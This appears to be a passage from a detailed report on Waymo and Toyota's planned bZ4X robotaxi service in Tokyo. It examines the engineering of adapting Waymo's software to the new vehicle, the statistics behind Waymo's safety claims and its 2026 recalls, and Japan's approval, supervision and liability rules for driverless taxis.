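| Maps | Street layout, signs and signals | Check that the new sensors can place the car on the map accurately |
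| Knowledge of traffic | Rules, and predictions of what others will do | Check the predictions with the new sensor data |
| Recordings | Where everyone was and how they moved | Recreate what the bZ4X's sensors would have detected |
| Vehicle control | General methods | Measure and tune steering, braking and acceleration |
| Safety tests | The list of scenes and the pass marks | Run the tests and collect new results |

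Adapting the software to the Toyota's sensor views may be the biggest job, because the vehicle and the sensor hardware will probably both change. Waymo's Tokyo recordings come from fifth-generation hardware on the I-Pace, while the bZ4X will most likely carry the sixth generation. The software has experience with both generations in American cities, but nobody has shown how well it drives in Tokyo with the sixth.

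Simulation could fill some of this gap. The World Model can convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's cameras and lidar would have detected in the same place. It should also be able to convert an I-Pace recording, which contains better data than a dashcam video, into the view from a bZ4X. Waymo has not described using it for this, and engineers would still need real drives to check the result.

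New sensor positions also create new blind spots. Suppose a roof sensor sits at height *H*, and the edge of the bonnet has height *b* and lies a distance *a* in front of the sensor. The bonnet then hides a strip of ground in front of the car with length *ab*/(*H* − *b*). With the sensor at 1.9 m and a bonnet edge that is 1 m high and 2 m away, the strip is 2.2 m long. Raising the bonnet edge by 5 cm would lengthen the strip by 25 cm. Sensors on the bumper can cover the strip, but engineers have to confirm that they do, since a small child or a dog could be in it.

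Turning is a little easier for the Toyota because its axles are closer together. The radius of a car's turn is roughly *L*/sin *δ*, where *L* is the distance between the front and rear axles and *δ* is the angle of the front wheels. *L* is about 2.99 metres on the I-Pace and 2.85 on the bZ4X, so if both cars could turn their wheels by 30 degrees, the radius would be 6.0 metres for the Jaguar and 5.7 for the Toyota. On a backstreet, a car may need that 30 cm to get around a corner without reversing. Software that still assumed the Jaguar's dimensions would probably be too cautious in the Toyota and waste time. If it underestimated the turning radius instead, the car could scrape a wall.

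Braking needs more care. If the Toyota's brakes responded a tenth of a second later than the Jaguar's, the car would travel 1.1 metres further at 40 km/h before it began to slow. Engineers have to measure the response time with cold and hot brakes, worn tyres, a full load of passengers and a wet road, and then repeat some of the tests on the backup braking system.

Waymo has published much more about adapting its software to new cities than to new vehicles. It describes starting in a city with mapping, simulation and supervised driving, followed by driverless operation, but about new vehicles it has mostly said that its sixth-generation hardware suits several models. Waymo already runs Jaguars and Ojais in the same American cities, which is the best evidence that the software can move between vehicles. The move from the Jaguar to the Ojai wasn't quick, but the bZ4X should benefit from that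 work if it uses the same hardware.

Nuro, an American self-driving company that Toyota has backed, is testing whether so much local preparation is necessary. In March 2026 it began driving in Tokyo with what TechRepublic's *Nuro Tests Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicles in Tokyo* (2026) calls a "zero-shot" approach. In machine learning, that means using a model on a task without first training it on examples of that task. TechRepublic treats the tests as an early trial of whether the software can adapt with less tuning for each place, not as proof that it can drive anywhere. Nuro has only a handful of cars in the city, all with safety drivers, according to Autofile's *Robotaxi testing in Tokyo* (2026). Cars that drive well under supervision may still be far from driving without it. Even so, good results would suggest that Waymo could shorten its preparations in later cities.

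The test location, which the partners have yet to announce, also affects how much of Waymo's work in Tokyo helps the bZ4X. If they pick the seven wards, the car can use the existing maps from the first day. If they start in Toyota City or Nagoya, Waymo will need new maps, and the recordings from Shibuya will be less useful on wider, faster roads. Several months of manual driving in the first cars would suggest that Waymo needs fresh data for the new car or the new place, while using the software to drive from the first week would mean that most of the Tokyo work had carried over.

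## Judging whether the car is safe without a driver

Dmitri Dolgov's claim that Waymo is "up to 20x safer" for serious crash injuries is based on driving in the United States, in cars not made by Toyota. Waymo publishes the underlying data, so outsiders can check the claim and judge how much of it might apply to a bZ4X in Japan.

### Where the 20-times claim comes from

Toyota's English release links the claim to a Waymo page comparing its crashes with those of human drivers. The comparison covers 271.3 million miles (437 million km) that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver through June 2026. About 92 million of those miles were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

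Waymo counts a crash as serious, regardless of fault, if the police recorded that anyone involved, inside or outside its car, died or suffered an incapacitating injury. Its cars had 95% fewer of these crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo also described this as "20x fewer" in a post on 24 September, and Dolgov repeated that figure five weeks later.

A 95% reduction in crashes leaves 5% of them, a 20-fold reduction (100 ÷ 5). An 82% reduction leaves 18%, a reduction of about 5.6-fold (100 ÷ 18). Each extra percentage point adds more to the multiple as the reduction approaches 100%.

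| Waymo's figure | Distance | Outcome | Reduction | Times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update before the Tokyo briefing | About 170 million miles | Serious or fatal injury | 92% | 12.5 |
| Tokyo briefing, March 2026 (English text) | 300 million km (186 million miles) | Not defined | 93% | 14.3 |
| June 2026 | More than 220 million miles | Serious or fatal injury | 94% | 16.7 |
| September 2026 | 271.3 million miles | Serious or fatal injury | 95% | 20 |
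| September 2026 | 271.3 million miles | Any reported injury | 82% | 5.6 |

At the Tokyo briefing, Saswat Panigrahi spoke of "a 93% improvement in safety performance". Waymo did not specify which outcome had improved, and the Japanese version of its announcement gives the figure as 92%. The 92% matches the reduction in serious or fatal injury crashes in Waymo's previous update, so the 93% is probably either the same measure with slightly newer data or a mistake. Waymo (2026) reported 94% in June.

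The rise from 92% to 95% may be based on very few crashes. Waymo's September figure of 55 fewer serious crashes, a 94.8% reduction before rounding, implies that its cars had three where human drivers would have had about 58. Three crashes would also fit the earlier percentages if the human rate stayed roughly the same. The percentage may have risen because Waymo drove another 100 million miles without a fourth serious crash. That would be good evidence that the system is safe, but not necessarily that it is getting safer.

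With only three crashes, chance matters a lot. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Compared with 58 expected crashes, that puts Waymo's advantage between about 7 and 94 times. A fourth crash would have cut the headline multiple from 19 to less than 15. The words "up to" in the release are misleading because 20 is close to the middle estimate rather than the top of the range.

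The 82% reduction is smaller but more certain. It implies about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and the same kind of interval puts the human crash rate at roughly 5 to 6.5 times the driverless rate.

Waymo's advantage is smaller for injuries in general because it avoids some kinds of crash much better than others. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes between vehicles where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169. A robotaxi can avoid running a red light, but it can do much less to prevent another driver from hitting it from behind.

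### How Waymo calculates the human rate

Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police crash records and traffic mileage in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road being compared, which exclude freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The resulting human rate for serious crashes is 0.21 per million miles, compared with 0.01 for Waymo.

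For injuries of any kind, the rates are 3.77 for human drivers and 0.67 for Waymo. Waymo raises the human rate here because an estimated 32% of injury crashes in the United States are not reported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82%, and the human rate would be 3.8 times Waymo's instead of 5.6 times. The correction is reasonable, but it relies on a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Waymo does not correct the human rate for serious crashes.

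The results by city are more useful for thinking about Japan than the total:

| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 3.5 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 10 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 2.9 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 6.2 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 7.9 |

Waymo's injury crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate. Its advantage over human drivers looks far larger in San Francisco than in Los Angeles, mainly because human drivers have many more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco. If drivers in the bZ4X's first service area are safer than American drivers, Waymo's advantage there will probably be smaller even if its cars drive just as well.

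### Published studies and their independence

The method behind these figures has been peer reviewed. In 2024, Kusano and colleagues compared 7.1 million driverless miles with human benchmarks in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, and in 2025 they extended the work to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo's summary of the larger study reports 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than the human benchmark, 82% fewer each for cyclists and motorcyclists, and 96% fewer at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* also reports an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries. Both papers come from Waymo's own research programme, and the reviewers checked the reasoning but did not collect the data again.

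The insurer Swiss Re used liability claims as evidence instead of crash counts. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) reported in *Heliyon* that there were 76% fewer property damage claims over 3.8 million Waymo miles than for human drivers, and no bodily injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Claims depend partly on who was at fault, so they usefully supplement crash counts made without regard to fault. Swiss Re has its own reasons to want accurate numbers, but it worked with Waymo, and three of the *Heliyon* paper's six authors also co-wrote the 7.1-million-mile study.

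Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, replacing each human driver with its system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how realistically Waymo simulates other people's behavior.

Truly independent research has become easier because Waymo lets anyone download its mileage and the reference number of each crash. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, has praised this openness, but he was not commenting on the size of the reduction.

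### The main objections

The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and speeding drivers, and many old cars. A careful, sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on existing traffic, and that nobody publishes separate mileage for sober or professional drivers. The Swiss Re work partly addresses the age of the cars. Compared only with vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. For Tokyo, the fairest benchmark might be taxi drivers like those at Nihon Kotsu, but these comparisons don't show whether Waymo is safer than they are.

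Critics also suspect that Waymo drives on easier roads. Waymo's weighting by district corrects for much of this, but it can't yet adjust for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The biggest gap is freeways, which Waymo leaves out because it has driven few miles on them. Its good record on city streets therefore doesn't show how safely it drives on freeways, where the failures described below occurred.

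The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety has criticized Waymo's small mileage, which it calculated was about 0.004% of what Americans drove in 2023, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. Waymo has the better argument on injuries, because the precision of the comparison depends on how many miles and crashes Waymo has, and hardly at all on how many miles everyone else drives.

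The group's point is stronger for deaths. A little over one person dies on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so average driving over Waymo's distance would involve about three deaths. Even a record of no deaths would barely distinguish skill from luck. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately, and it includes deaths in the serious category.

Another complaint is that a robotaxi often drives empty, with nobody inside to get hurt, but this probably explains little of Waymo's advantage. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, almost the same as its reduction in injury crashes.

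Waymo itself supplies the crash reports and the mileage. Federal rules require it to report even minor crashes, and the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can investigate if the reports look wrong. When Waymo cannot get a police report in time, it marks the severity of the crash as unknown. Only three serious crashes are known, so one late report could change the result noticeably. Waymo also leaves out crashes that involved no contact with its car, even if the car may have contributed to them. It does so because police statistics treat human drivers the same way. The choice is fair, but the comparison therefore omits crashes caused by a car that was not itself touched, whether Waymo or a human was driving.

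The main limitation of Waymo's crash record for judging the bZ4X is that it comes from other vehicles, and most of it must have come from Jaguars with older sensors. The Toyota will need its own safety case, a structured argument that sets out the possible hazards, the acceptable level of risk for each and the test results. Waymo relies on a safety case to judge whether a new configuration is safe enough, and does not treat crash data as proof.

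### The failures of 2026

Waymo had several failures in 2026 that its injury statistics would mostly miss, because nobody was hurt.

| Failure | Response and latest status |
|---|---|
| Cars that had stopped for school buses set off again while the red lights were still flashing | Recall in December 2025. NHTSA reopened the matter in November 2026 |
| An empty car slowed for a flooded road in April but did not stop | Recall in May, with limits on where and when cars could drive. A final fix was still in development that month |
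| Cars entered freeway roadworks 13 times in April and May | Recall and new software in June |
| Cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 more times between 1 October and 9 November | Recall in November. No final fix by 30 November |
| A car crashed after following a police officer's directions | Recall in November. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November |

The freeway failures are the most worrying because Waymo thought it had fixed them. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described six cars driving past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April and seven driving between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The software had either failed to recognize the roadworks or prioritized avoiding another hazard. Waymo updated the software, enabled its remote staff to help more, and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

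By October, Waymo's cars had started entering closed freeway lanes again. On 6 November, Waymo changed the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but three cars entered lanes closed off with cones on 9 November, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The June update did not solve the problem, and outsiders can't tell whether it made the problem rarer because Waymo does not publish how far its cars drove on freeways in each period.

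California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited three cars that had entered roadworks on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another that had tried to get past highway patrol cars slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates these events to 5 and 6 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places them in the following week. The Burlingame cars may therefore be the three from 9 November.

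Waymo then also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets to "evaluate our performance", Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. This was its second freeway pause of the year. Waymo kept operating on ordinary streets and continued to test on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably handle roadworks and emergency vehicles, and it has set no date for lifting the ban.

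Waymo filed its two November recalls on the 19th. One concerns closed lanes, and Rivers reports that the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. That recall covers both fifth- and sixth-generation cars. The June recall covered only the fifth generation, because no others could drive on freeways without a driver.

The other recall followed a crash in which something temporarily hid the officer from the car's view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver would normally remember that the officer was there. This failure matters particularly in Japan, where private guards with flags or illuminated batons direct traffic around roadworks on many ordinary streets. The Waymo Driver has to recognize these guards, keep track of them when a lorry passes in front, and distinguish them from police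 officers, whose signals have more legal force.

The flood incident was a failure of judgement. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo stated that the car detected water that might be too deep but continued at a lower speed on a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo temporarily kept its cars off such roads when flooding was likely. It could do the same in Tokyo during typhoons, but passengers would then lose the service on some of the days when they most wanted a taxi.

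The school bus problem shows that a completed recall does not guarantee a working fix. Waymo had already updated the affected cars when it described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). NHTSA has now opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 vehicles, and most of the violations under review happened after the update. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

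Another kind of failure is a mass stoppage, in which many cars stop at once. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark and blocked other vehicles, and Waymo suspended the service. The safety data include crashes in which another driver hits a stopped Waymo, but not cases where a stopped car only delays an ambulance. California has since given local emergency officials the power to declare temporary zones that driverless cars must leave and may not enter, according to Sierra Daily News, but this helps only if the cars can still move. An earthquake in Tokyo could knock out traffic lights across a much larger area.

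The freeway entries also came in groups, with five cars in Phoenix on 19 April and seven in the Bay Area on 18 May. Cars with the same software can make the same mistake on the same night, whereas human drivers make most of their mistakes separately. The usual confidence intervals assume that crashes are independent, so they may understate the risk of a rare fault that affects the whole fleet.

### What a year of driving in Japan could prove

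If 100 bZ4X robotaxis each drive 200 km a day, they cover 7.3 million km in a year. If nobody is seriously injured in that time, the true risk could still be well above zero, because the result may be due to luck.

When no serious injuries have occurred, statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate how high the true rate could still be. If serious injuries happen at an average rate *λ* per kilometre, the chance of none in a distance *D* is *e*^(−*λD*), which falls to 5% when *λD* is about 3. For 7.3 million km without a serious injury, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore 3 divided by 7.3 million km, or 0.41 per million km.

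Japan's National Police Agency counted roughly 2,700 deaths and 27,000 serious injuries on the roads in 2024, and vehicles in Japan cover around 700 billion km a year. That is about 0.043 deaths or serious injuries per million km. If the robotaxis drove 7.3 million km in a year without causing any, the upper bound on their rate would still be nearly ten times as high. Over the same distance, average Japanese drivers would be expected to kill or seriously injure only about 0.3 people, and would have about a 73% chance of harming no one that badly.

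| What Waymo wants to show, with 95% confidence | Distance without a serious injury | Time with 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Rate below its American human benchmark (0.13 per million km) | 23 million km | About 3 years |
| Rate below the Japanese average (0.043) | 70 million km | Nearly 10 years |
| Rate 95% below the Japanese average | 1.4 billion km | About 190 years |

A fleet of 1,000 cars would need a tenth of the time, but a single serious injury would lengthen all these periods. The comparison is also rough, because the Japanese rate counts injured people while Waymo counts its vehicles in serious crashes. Japanese police define a serious injury as one needing at least 30 days of treatment. The national average includes expressways and country roads, so the rate on crowded Tokyo streets could be quite different.

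Minor injuries are more common, but counting them would not settle the question quickly either. Japan has about 290,000 injury crashes a year, or 0.41 per million km. Waymo's American rate is almost the same, at 0.67 per million miles, or 0.42 per million km. Waymo may still be safer than a Japanese driver, because the Japanese rate would be higher if it counted every vehicle in each crash and included unreported crashes, and Waymo's rate includes many crashes in which Americans drove into its cars. But Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes in the United States is not enough reason to expect the same reduction in Japan.

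Local driving can show that the cars are dangerous sooner than it can prove they are safe. If the 100 cars seriously injured two people in their first year, that would be a bad sign, because average drivers covering the same distance would do as badly only about one year in 25. Engineers could learn even more from frequent events. A sudden stop or a safety driver taking over, if it happened once every 10,000 km, would occur about 730 times in the year, enough to compare the Toyota with the Jaguar or one software version with the next. Engineers would still have to assume that fewer of these events also means fewer serious injuries.

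To show that the car rarely causes serious injuries, Waymo will have to rely mainly on its American record, supported by simulation and component tests, and argue that the Toyota drives well enough in Japan for that record to apply. American crash-reporting rules do not cover Waymo's Japanese fleet, so outsiders will be able to test this argument only if Waymo or the Japanese authorities publish the bZ4X's mileage and crashes separately from those of the Jaguars.

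## Getting permission to run driverless taxis in Japan

Toyota and Waymo need little new permission for the tests they have promised for 2027 if a safety driver sits at the wheel. Japanese law then treats the robotaxi as a car with driver assistance (Level 2), however well it drives itself. In March 2026, a truck from the Japanese company T2 drove about 500 km between the Tokyo and Osaka regions with no manual intervention, but was still legally Level 2. According to the transport ministry's application guide, *公道での自動運転の申請に関する手引き* (2024), such a vehicle always needs inspection and registration. Other procedures, such as an exemption from a design rule, depend on the vehicle and the test.

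Once nobody is driving, three laws apply.

| Approval | Law | Authority | What the applicant submits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and automated driving equipment | Road Transport Vehicle Act | Transport ministry, through its regional bureaus | Technical description, safety evidence and proposed operating conditions |
| Permit for specified automated operation | Road Traffic Act | Public safety commission of every prefecture on the route | Operating plan, vehicle papers, company records, and drawings or photographs of the equipment |
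| Taxi business licence | Road Transportation Act | Transport ministry, through its regional bureaus | Business plan, fares and conditions of carriage |

The government's *審査に必要な手続の透明性・公平性を確保するための取組* (June 2024) gives about 11 months as the usual time for the Level 4 review and paperwork, and sets out measures to shorten it. That figure covers the whole process, so it is a poor guide to how long any single approval takes.

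### Approving the car

Since an amendment in May 2019, the Road Transport Vehicle Act has treated a self-driving system as a regulated part of the car, like the brakes. The basic standard is that, while the system is on, it must not endanger other traffic and must keep the people on board safe. The regional bureau also sets the conditions in which the system may drive, so the operational design domain becomes a legal limit. If the car meets something outside that limit, it has to stop safely by itself, as 加藤 (2023) explained in slides for a government automated-driving project.

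Because the standard is so general, most of the detail is in a safety guideline that the ministry issued in June 2024 and updated in September 2025. The ministry's automated driving working group (2025), in *中間とりまとめ*, set out four principles for the update:

- The car obeys the Road Traffic Act.
- It causes no crash as long as other road users obey the Act too.
- It avoids crashes as far as possible when they don't.
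- If it cannot avoid a crash, it limits the harm as far as possible.

The applicant shows this for each scene, using simulation and test tracks, and the car has to do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". This is a harder test than the one behind Waymo's American statistics, which compare its cars with average drivers. It is also a different kind of test, because a company with an excellent injury record could still fail a scene in which a child runs out from behind a parked van. The economy ministry has prepared 58 basic scenes and added scenes with blind spots in fiscal 2025.

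The ordinary bZ4X is already on sale in Japan, so Toyota does not have to prove again that basic parts such as the seat belts work. The new evidence would cover Waymo's equipment and how it connects to the steering and brakes. A car without a steering wheel or pedals currently needs an individual exemption, because many standards are written for cars with a driver. The bZ4X can avoid this if it keeps those controls, as Waymo's other cars do.

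Approval under today's rules may not last for the life of the car. A United Nations forum was due to agree on international rules for automated driving in June 2026, and Japan intends to apply rule changes to new cars after a grace period. For cars already in use, it will decide case by case, based on the seriousness of the risk and the difficulty of the change.

### The permit for specified automated operation

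The permit has existed since 1 April 2023. The National Police Agency's *特定自動運行許可に係る申請書等の記載要領* (2024) is the clearest guide to the permit's conditions. It tells applicants what to write and what the police will look for.

The operating plan has to identify each car by model, registration and chassis number. It also covers the route, days and hours, the expected passengers, and the weather in which the cars will not run. The agency rejects vague answers such as "daytime" or "no bad weather". The applicant should draw the route on a map and attach a timetable or something equally exact.

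These forms suit a shuttle bus better than a taxi, which has no timetable and goes where the passenger asks. A robotaxi company could presumably mark every street it wants to use and give its operating hours, but the police would have to consider thousands of junctions instead of a dozen.

Police also check whether the cars would disrupt other traffic by stopping very often, driving far below the speed limit, or blocking a road while staff are on their way. Waymo's mass stoppage in San Francisco would be relevant to this check.

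The applicant must also show that the service is useful to local people. A copy of a taxi licence application can help to prove this, so the company can apply for the permit while its licence application is pending. However, the document setting the car's operating conditions must accompany the permit application, so vehicle approval has to come before the permit.

A company that loses its permit in one prefecture cannot get another anywhere in Japan for five years. The ban also covers any other company with an officer who was an officer of the first company when the problem arose. This gives a company that hopes to expand from Tokyo to Osaka a strong reason to withdraw faulty cars before a commission orders it to.

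Permit holders must follow the same traffic rules as everyone else, which causes some odd problems. Tier IV, a Japanese developer of self-driving software, described one near Shiojiri station at a government regulatory reform meeting (規制改革推進会議, *地域活性化・人手不足対応ワーキング・グループ（第10回） 議事録* [minutes], 2026). Local drivers turn left into the second lane and continue straight into the lane for the station. The law requires drivers to keep to the left edge when turning left, so Tier IV's vehicle takes the first lane and then has to change lanes twice within a short distance. Tier IV thinks this surprises other drivers and could cause a crash.

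### Who supervises a car without a driver

Every permit holder must appoint a supervisor, the 特定自動運行主任者, who either rides in the car or works at a remote site. The supervisor does not drive and has no general duty to watch the road ahead. A remote supervisor's main job is to check that the monitoring equipment works, end the automated drive at once if it doesn't, and deal with whatever happens after a car stops.

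The supervisor must be able to use the equipment and must not have lost the sight of both eyes or the hearing of both ears. They need a driving licence only if the plan has them drive the car after it stops.

The law asks much more of the remote equipment. It has to provide:

- live, clear pictures in every direction around the car and inside it, with sound and the car's location;
- a voice connection to people in the car and people standing next to it;
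- an immediate warning when pictures, sound or location fail;
- a recording of all of this, and protection against hackers.

When a car stops, the supervisor checks whether a police officer is giving it orders, whether an ambulance or fire engine needs to get past, whether the car is parked illegally, and whether it is on a railway crossing or an expressway. After a crash, the supervisor calls the fire service, which runs Japan's ambulances, reports to the police and sends a colleague to the scene. The permit holder must keep response staff close enough to reach any point on the route in a reasonable time. In central Tokyo this could require several small bases, because a stopped robotaxi may cause a traffic jam that delays the response car.

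The police guide sets no limit on how many cars one supervisor may handle. Officials want each supervisor to handle more cars, because having a remote supervisor for every car would save no labour. デジタル社会推進会議's *モビリティ・ロードマップ 2026* (2026), the government's annual plan for new transport services, describes a future in which one person monitors dozens of vehicles.

Waymo's remote assistance is a separate matter, because its staff advise a car that is still driving itself. The police agency studied this in fiscal 2025 and settled on a general approach to advising stuck cars. If staff steered the car remotely, they could also need a road-use permit. The rules are also unclear about gaps in the mobile signal. When a lawyer at the reform meeting asked about tunnels, the agency said it would judge the necessary connection quality case by case.

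### The taxi licence and the technology company

The permit allows a company to run driverless cars but not to sell rides in them. Selling rides requires a taxi licence, whose holder must set fares, accept passengers, look after them and manage the fleet safely. Nihon Kotsu has a taxi licence and Waymo's expertise is in the driving, so the law has to allow them to share the work.

Until 2025, a taxi company could hand over "routine tasks", such as opening doors, to a contractor, but the rules did not define how far that went. On 31 March 2025 the transport ministry issued a notice on outsourcing the management of driverless passenger transport (特定自動運行旅客運送の管理の受委託について). Under the notice, the contractor no longer needs its own taxi licence, but it must hold the driverless permit or appear in the operating plan, and it must be as capable of running the service safely as a taxi company. The ministry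 must approve the arrangement under Article 35 of the Road Transportation Act.

Under the notice, the taxi company and its contractor agree on the operating plan and manuals in advance. The contractor reports to the taxi company every day and follows its urgent safety instructions. The taxi company holds a roll call before work for contractor staff who carry out the legal duties of a safety attendant, such as helping passengers after a crash. If a ride is interrupted, the contractor contacts the taxi company while calling the police or fire service, and the two companies decide together how the passenger will continue. They must also discuss anything the manuals do not cover. That could be difficult if many cars stop at once in the middle of the night, so the quality of the manuals is very important.

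The companies can also continue to treat work as routine, without Article 35 approval, if they write down every decision beforehand. Some tasks cannot be outsourced this way even if both companies agree.

A taxi company normally needs one qualified operations manager for up to 39 cars and another for each further 40, so a fleet of 100 would need three. The working group expected driverless cars to create less work for these managers but did not set a new ratio. For now, the ministry will decide the number for each applicant.

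### Who answers for a crash

The taxi company is the first party liable to an injured person. Japan's compulsory car insurance law holds liable whoever controls a vehicle's use and benefits from it, and the working group concluded that this is still the taxi company even when a contractor manages the driving. Passengers are never liable on this basis.

The taxi company can avoid liability only by proving all three of these things: that it and its driver (here, the people doing the driver's remaining duties) took proper care, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the car had no defect or malfunction. The working group interpreted these conditions strictly. The taxi company has not taken proper care if the contractor was careless in updating software or maps, repairing the car or checking the monitoring equipment. A car that becomes dangerous because outside data are wrong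 or the connection drops may count as defective.

| Party | What it answers for |
|---|---|
| Taxi company | Injuries to anyone outside or inside the car, and the contract with the passenger. The ministry can suspend its cars or cancel its licence |
| Permit holder, if it is another company | Its own negligence. The outsourcing contract must make it jointly liable when both companies are at fault. It can lose the permit |
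| Carmaker | Defects in the car, including claims from an insurer that has already paid the victim |
| Software supplier | Usually repayment to the others under contract, or damages for its own negligence |

Suppose Waymo failed to update a map, and a taxi run by Nihon Kotsu hit a cyclist as a result. The cyclist could claim compensation from Nihon Kotsu without investigating the map. Nihon Kotsu or its insurer would pay and then try to recover the money from Waymo. This spares the cyclist a dispute over software, which is left to companies that can afford experts.

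Toyota faces more liability risk with the bZ4X than it would if Waymo fitted the hardware elsewhere. Under Japan's Product Liability Act, software alone is generally not a product, but a car that contains faulty software can be a defective one. Because Toyota will install the Waymo Driver at Takaoka, a court would probably regard Toyota as the manufacturer of the complete robotaxi. The companies have not published their contract, which presumably addresses this liability.

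Finding the cause of a crash may be difficult because ITARDA, the private foundation that investigates crashes involving automated cars, cannot require anyone to talk. By May 2025 it had completed one such investigation, and in some cases it could not properly interview everyone involved, including crash victims. The working group wanted to give the job to the Japan Transport Safety Board, which investigates plane and train accidents and can demand evidence. The board would cover deaths and serious injuries, crashes that could have caused them, and dangerous violations such as running a red light. It would question foreign companies through their Japanese partners. As of July 2026 the government was still preparing this change, so a robotaxi service could open before the board has the power to investigate it.

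### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The government has changed procedures and guidance more than the basic laws.

| Date | Text or measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Transport ministry notice on outsourcing | Lets a technology company without a taxi licence manage driverless taxis |
| 30 May 2025 | Working group's interim report | Sets out liability, safety principles and plans for crash investigation |
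| July 2025 | *自動運転移動サービス社会実装・事業化の手引き*, second edition | Brings advice on applications and earlier cases together in one handbook |
| September 2025 | Updated vehicle safety guideline | Requires automated cars to obey local traffic law |
| October 2025 | Police consultation channel | Developers can ask how traffic law applies at a particular place |
| 16 January 2026 | Third Basic Plan on Transport Policy | Sets a target of 10,000 automated service vehicles by fiscal 2030 |
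| March 2026 | Selection of 13 priority areas | Concentrates government help on services due around fiscal 2027 |
| 21 July 2026 | Mobility Roadmap 2026 | Keeps the target and lists the remaining obstacles |

The consultation channel looks like the most useful of these for a company already testing in Tokyo. By May 2026 developers had submitted about 80 cases. One developer asked whether a car could drive over a striped zone to reach a right-turn lane when the queue was long, and the police agency answered that the law does not forbid it. Without that answer, a cautious engineer might have programmed the car to wait behind the queue and block a lane.

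The targets are less convincing. In 2024 the government wanted driverless services in about 50 places around fiscal 2025 and in 100 or more by fiscal 2027. Companies and local authorities ran trials in more than 60 places in fiscal 2025, but the prefectures had granted only 12 permits by May 2026, two of them for Shiojiri. The newer target is 10,000 vehicles rather than a number of places. When a member of the reform meeting asked how many would be on the road each year until 2030, the transport ministry had no yearly figures. According to 环球网's *Waymo宣布拟2027年在东京落地无人驾驶网约车服务* (2026), Waymo's Tokyo service is due to grow to about 100 robotaxis, or about 1% of the target.

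The expected date for robotaxis has also moved, from 2026 in an earlier ministry roadmap, *自動運転タクシーの実装に向けたロードマップ*, to fiscal 2027 in the July 2026 roadmap. Fiscal 2027 runs until the end of March 2028, so a service that opened that month would still be on schedule.

### The Level 4 services Japan has already permitted

Most of the 12 permits the police have approved so far are for short trials or small areas, and the best-known ones are for services very different from a city robotaxi.

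| Service | Route | Top speed | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiheiji, Fukui, since 2023 | About 2 km of a former railway line, with a guide cable in the ground | About 12 km/h | Remote, with one person for up to three carts |
| Matsuyama, Ehime, since December 2024 | Fixed bus route of under 1 km | About 35 km/h | On board |
| Hitachi, Ibaraki, since 2025 | About 6 km, mostly a bus-only road that crosses public ones | About 40 km/h | On board |
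| Kashiwa, Chiba, since January 2026 | Fixed bus route in mixed traffic, with data from traffic lights | Not given in the roadmap | Not given in the roadmap |
| Waymo's planned Tokyo service | Any trip within the main central districts | Not announced | Nobody on board |

Speed is the smallest of these differences, since traffic on Tokyo's side streets is slow. Choice of route matters more, because a bus operator can study every junction on its route and ask the road authority to cut back a hedge or add a sensor, but a taxi company cannot do that for all of central Tokyo. Even on fixed routes in the 13 priority areas, people reportedly still have to take over at station forecourts, on right turns, and around parked cars and bicycles, all of which a Tokyo taxi would meet on an ordinary trip.

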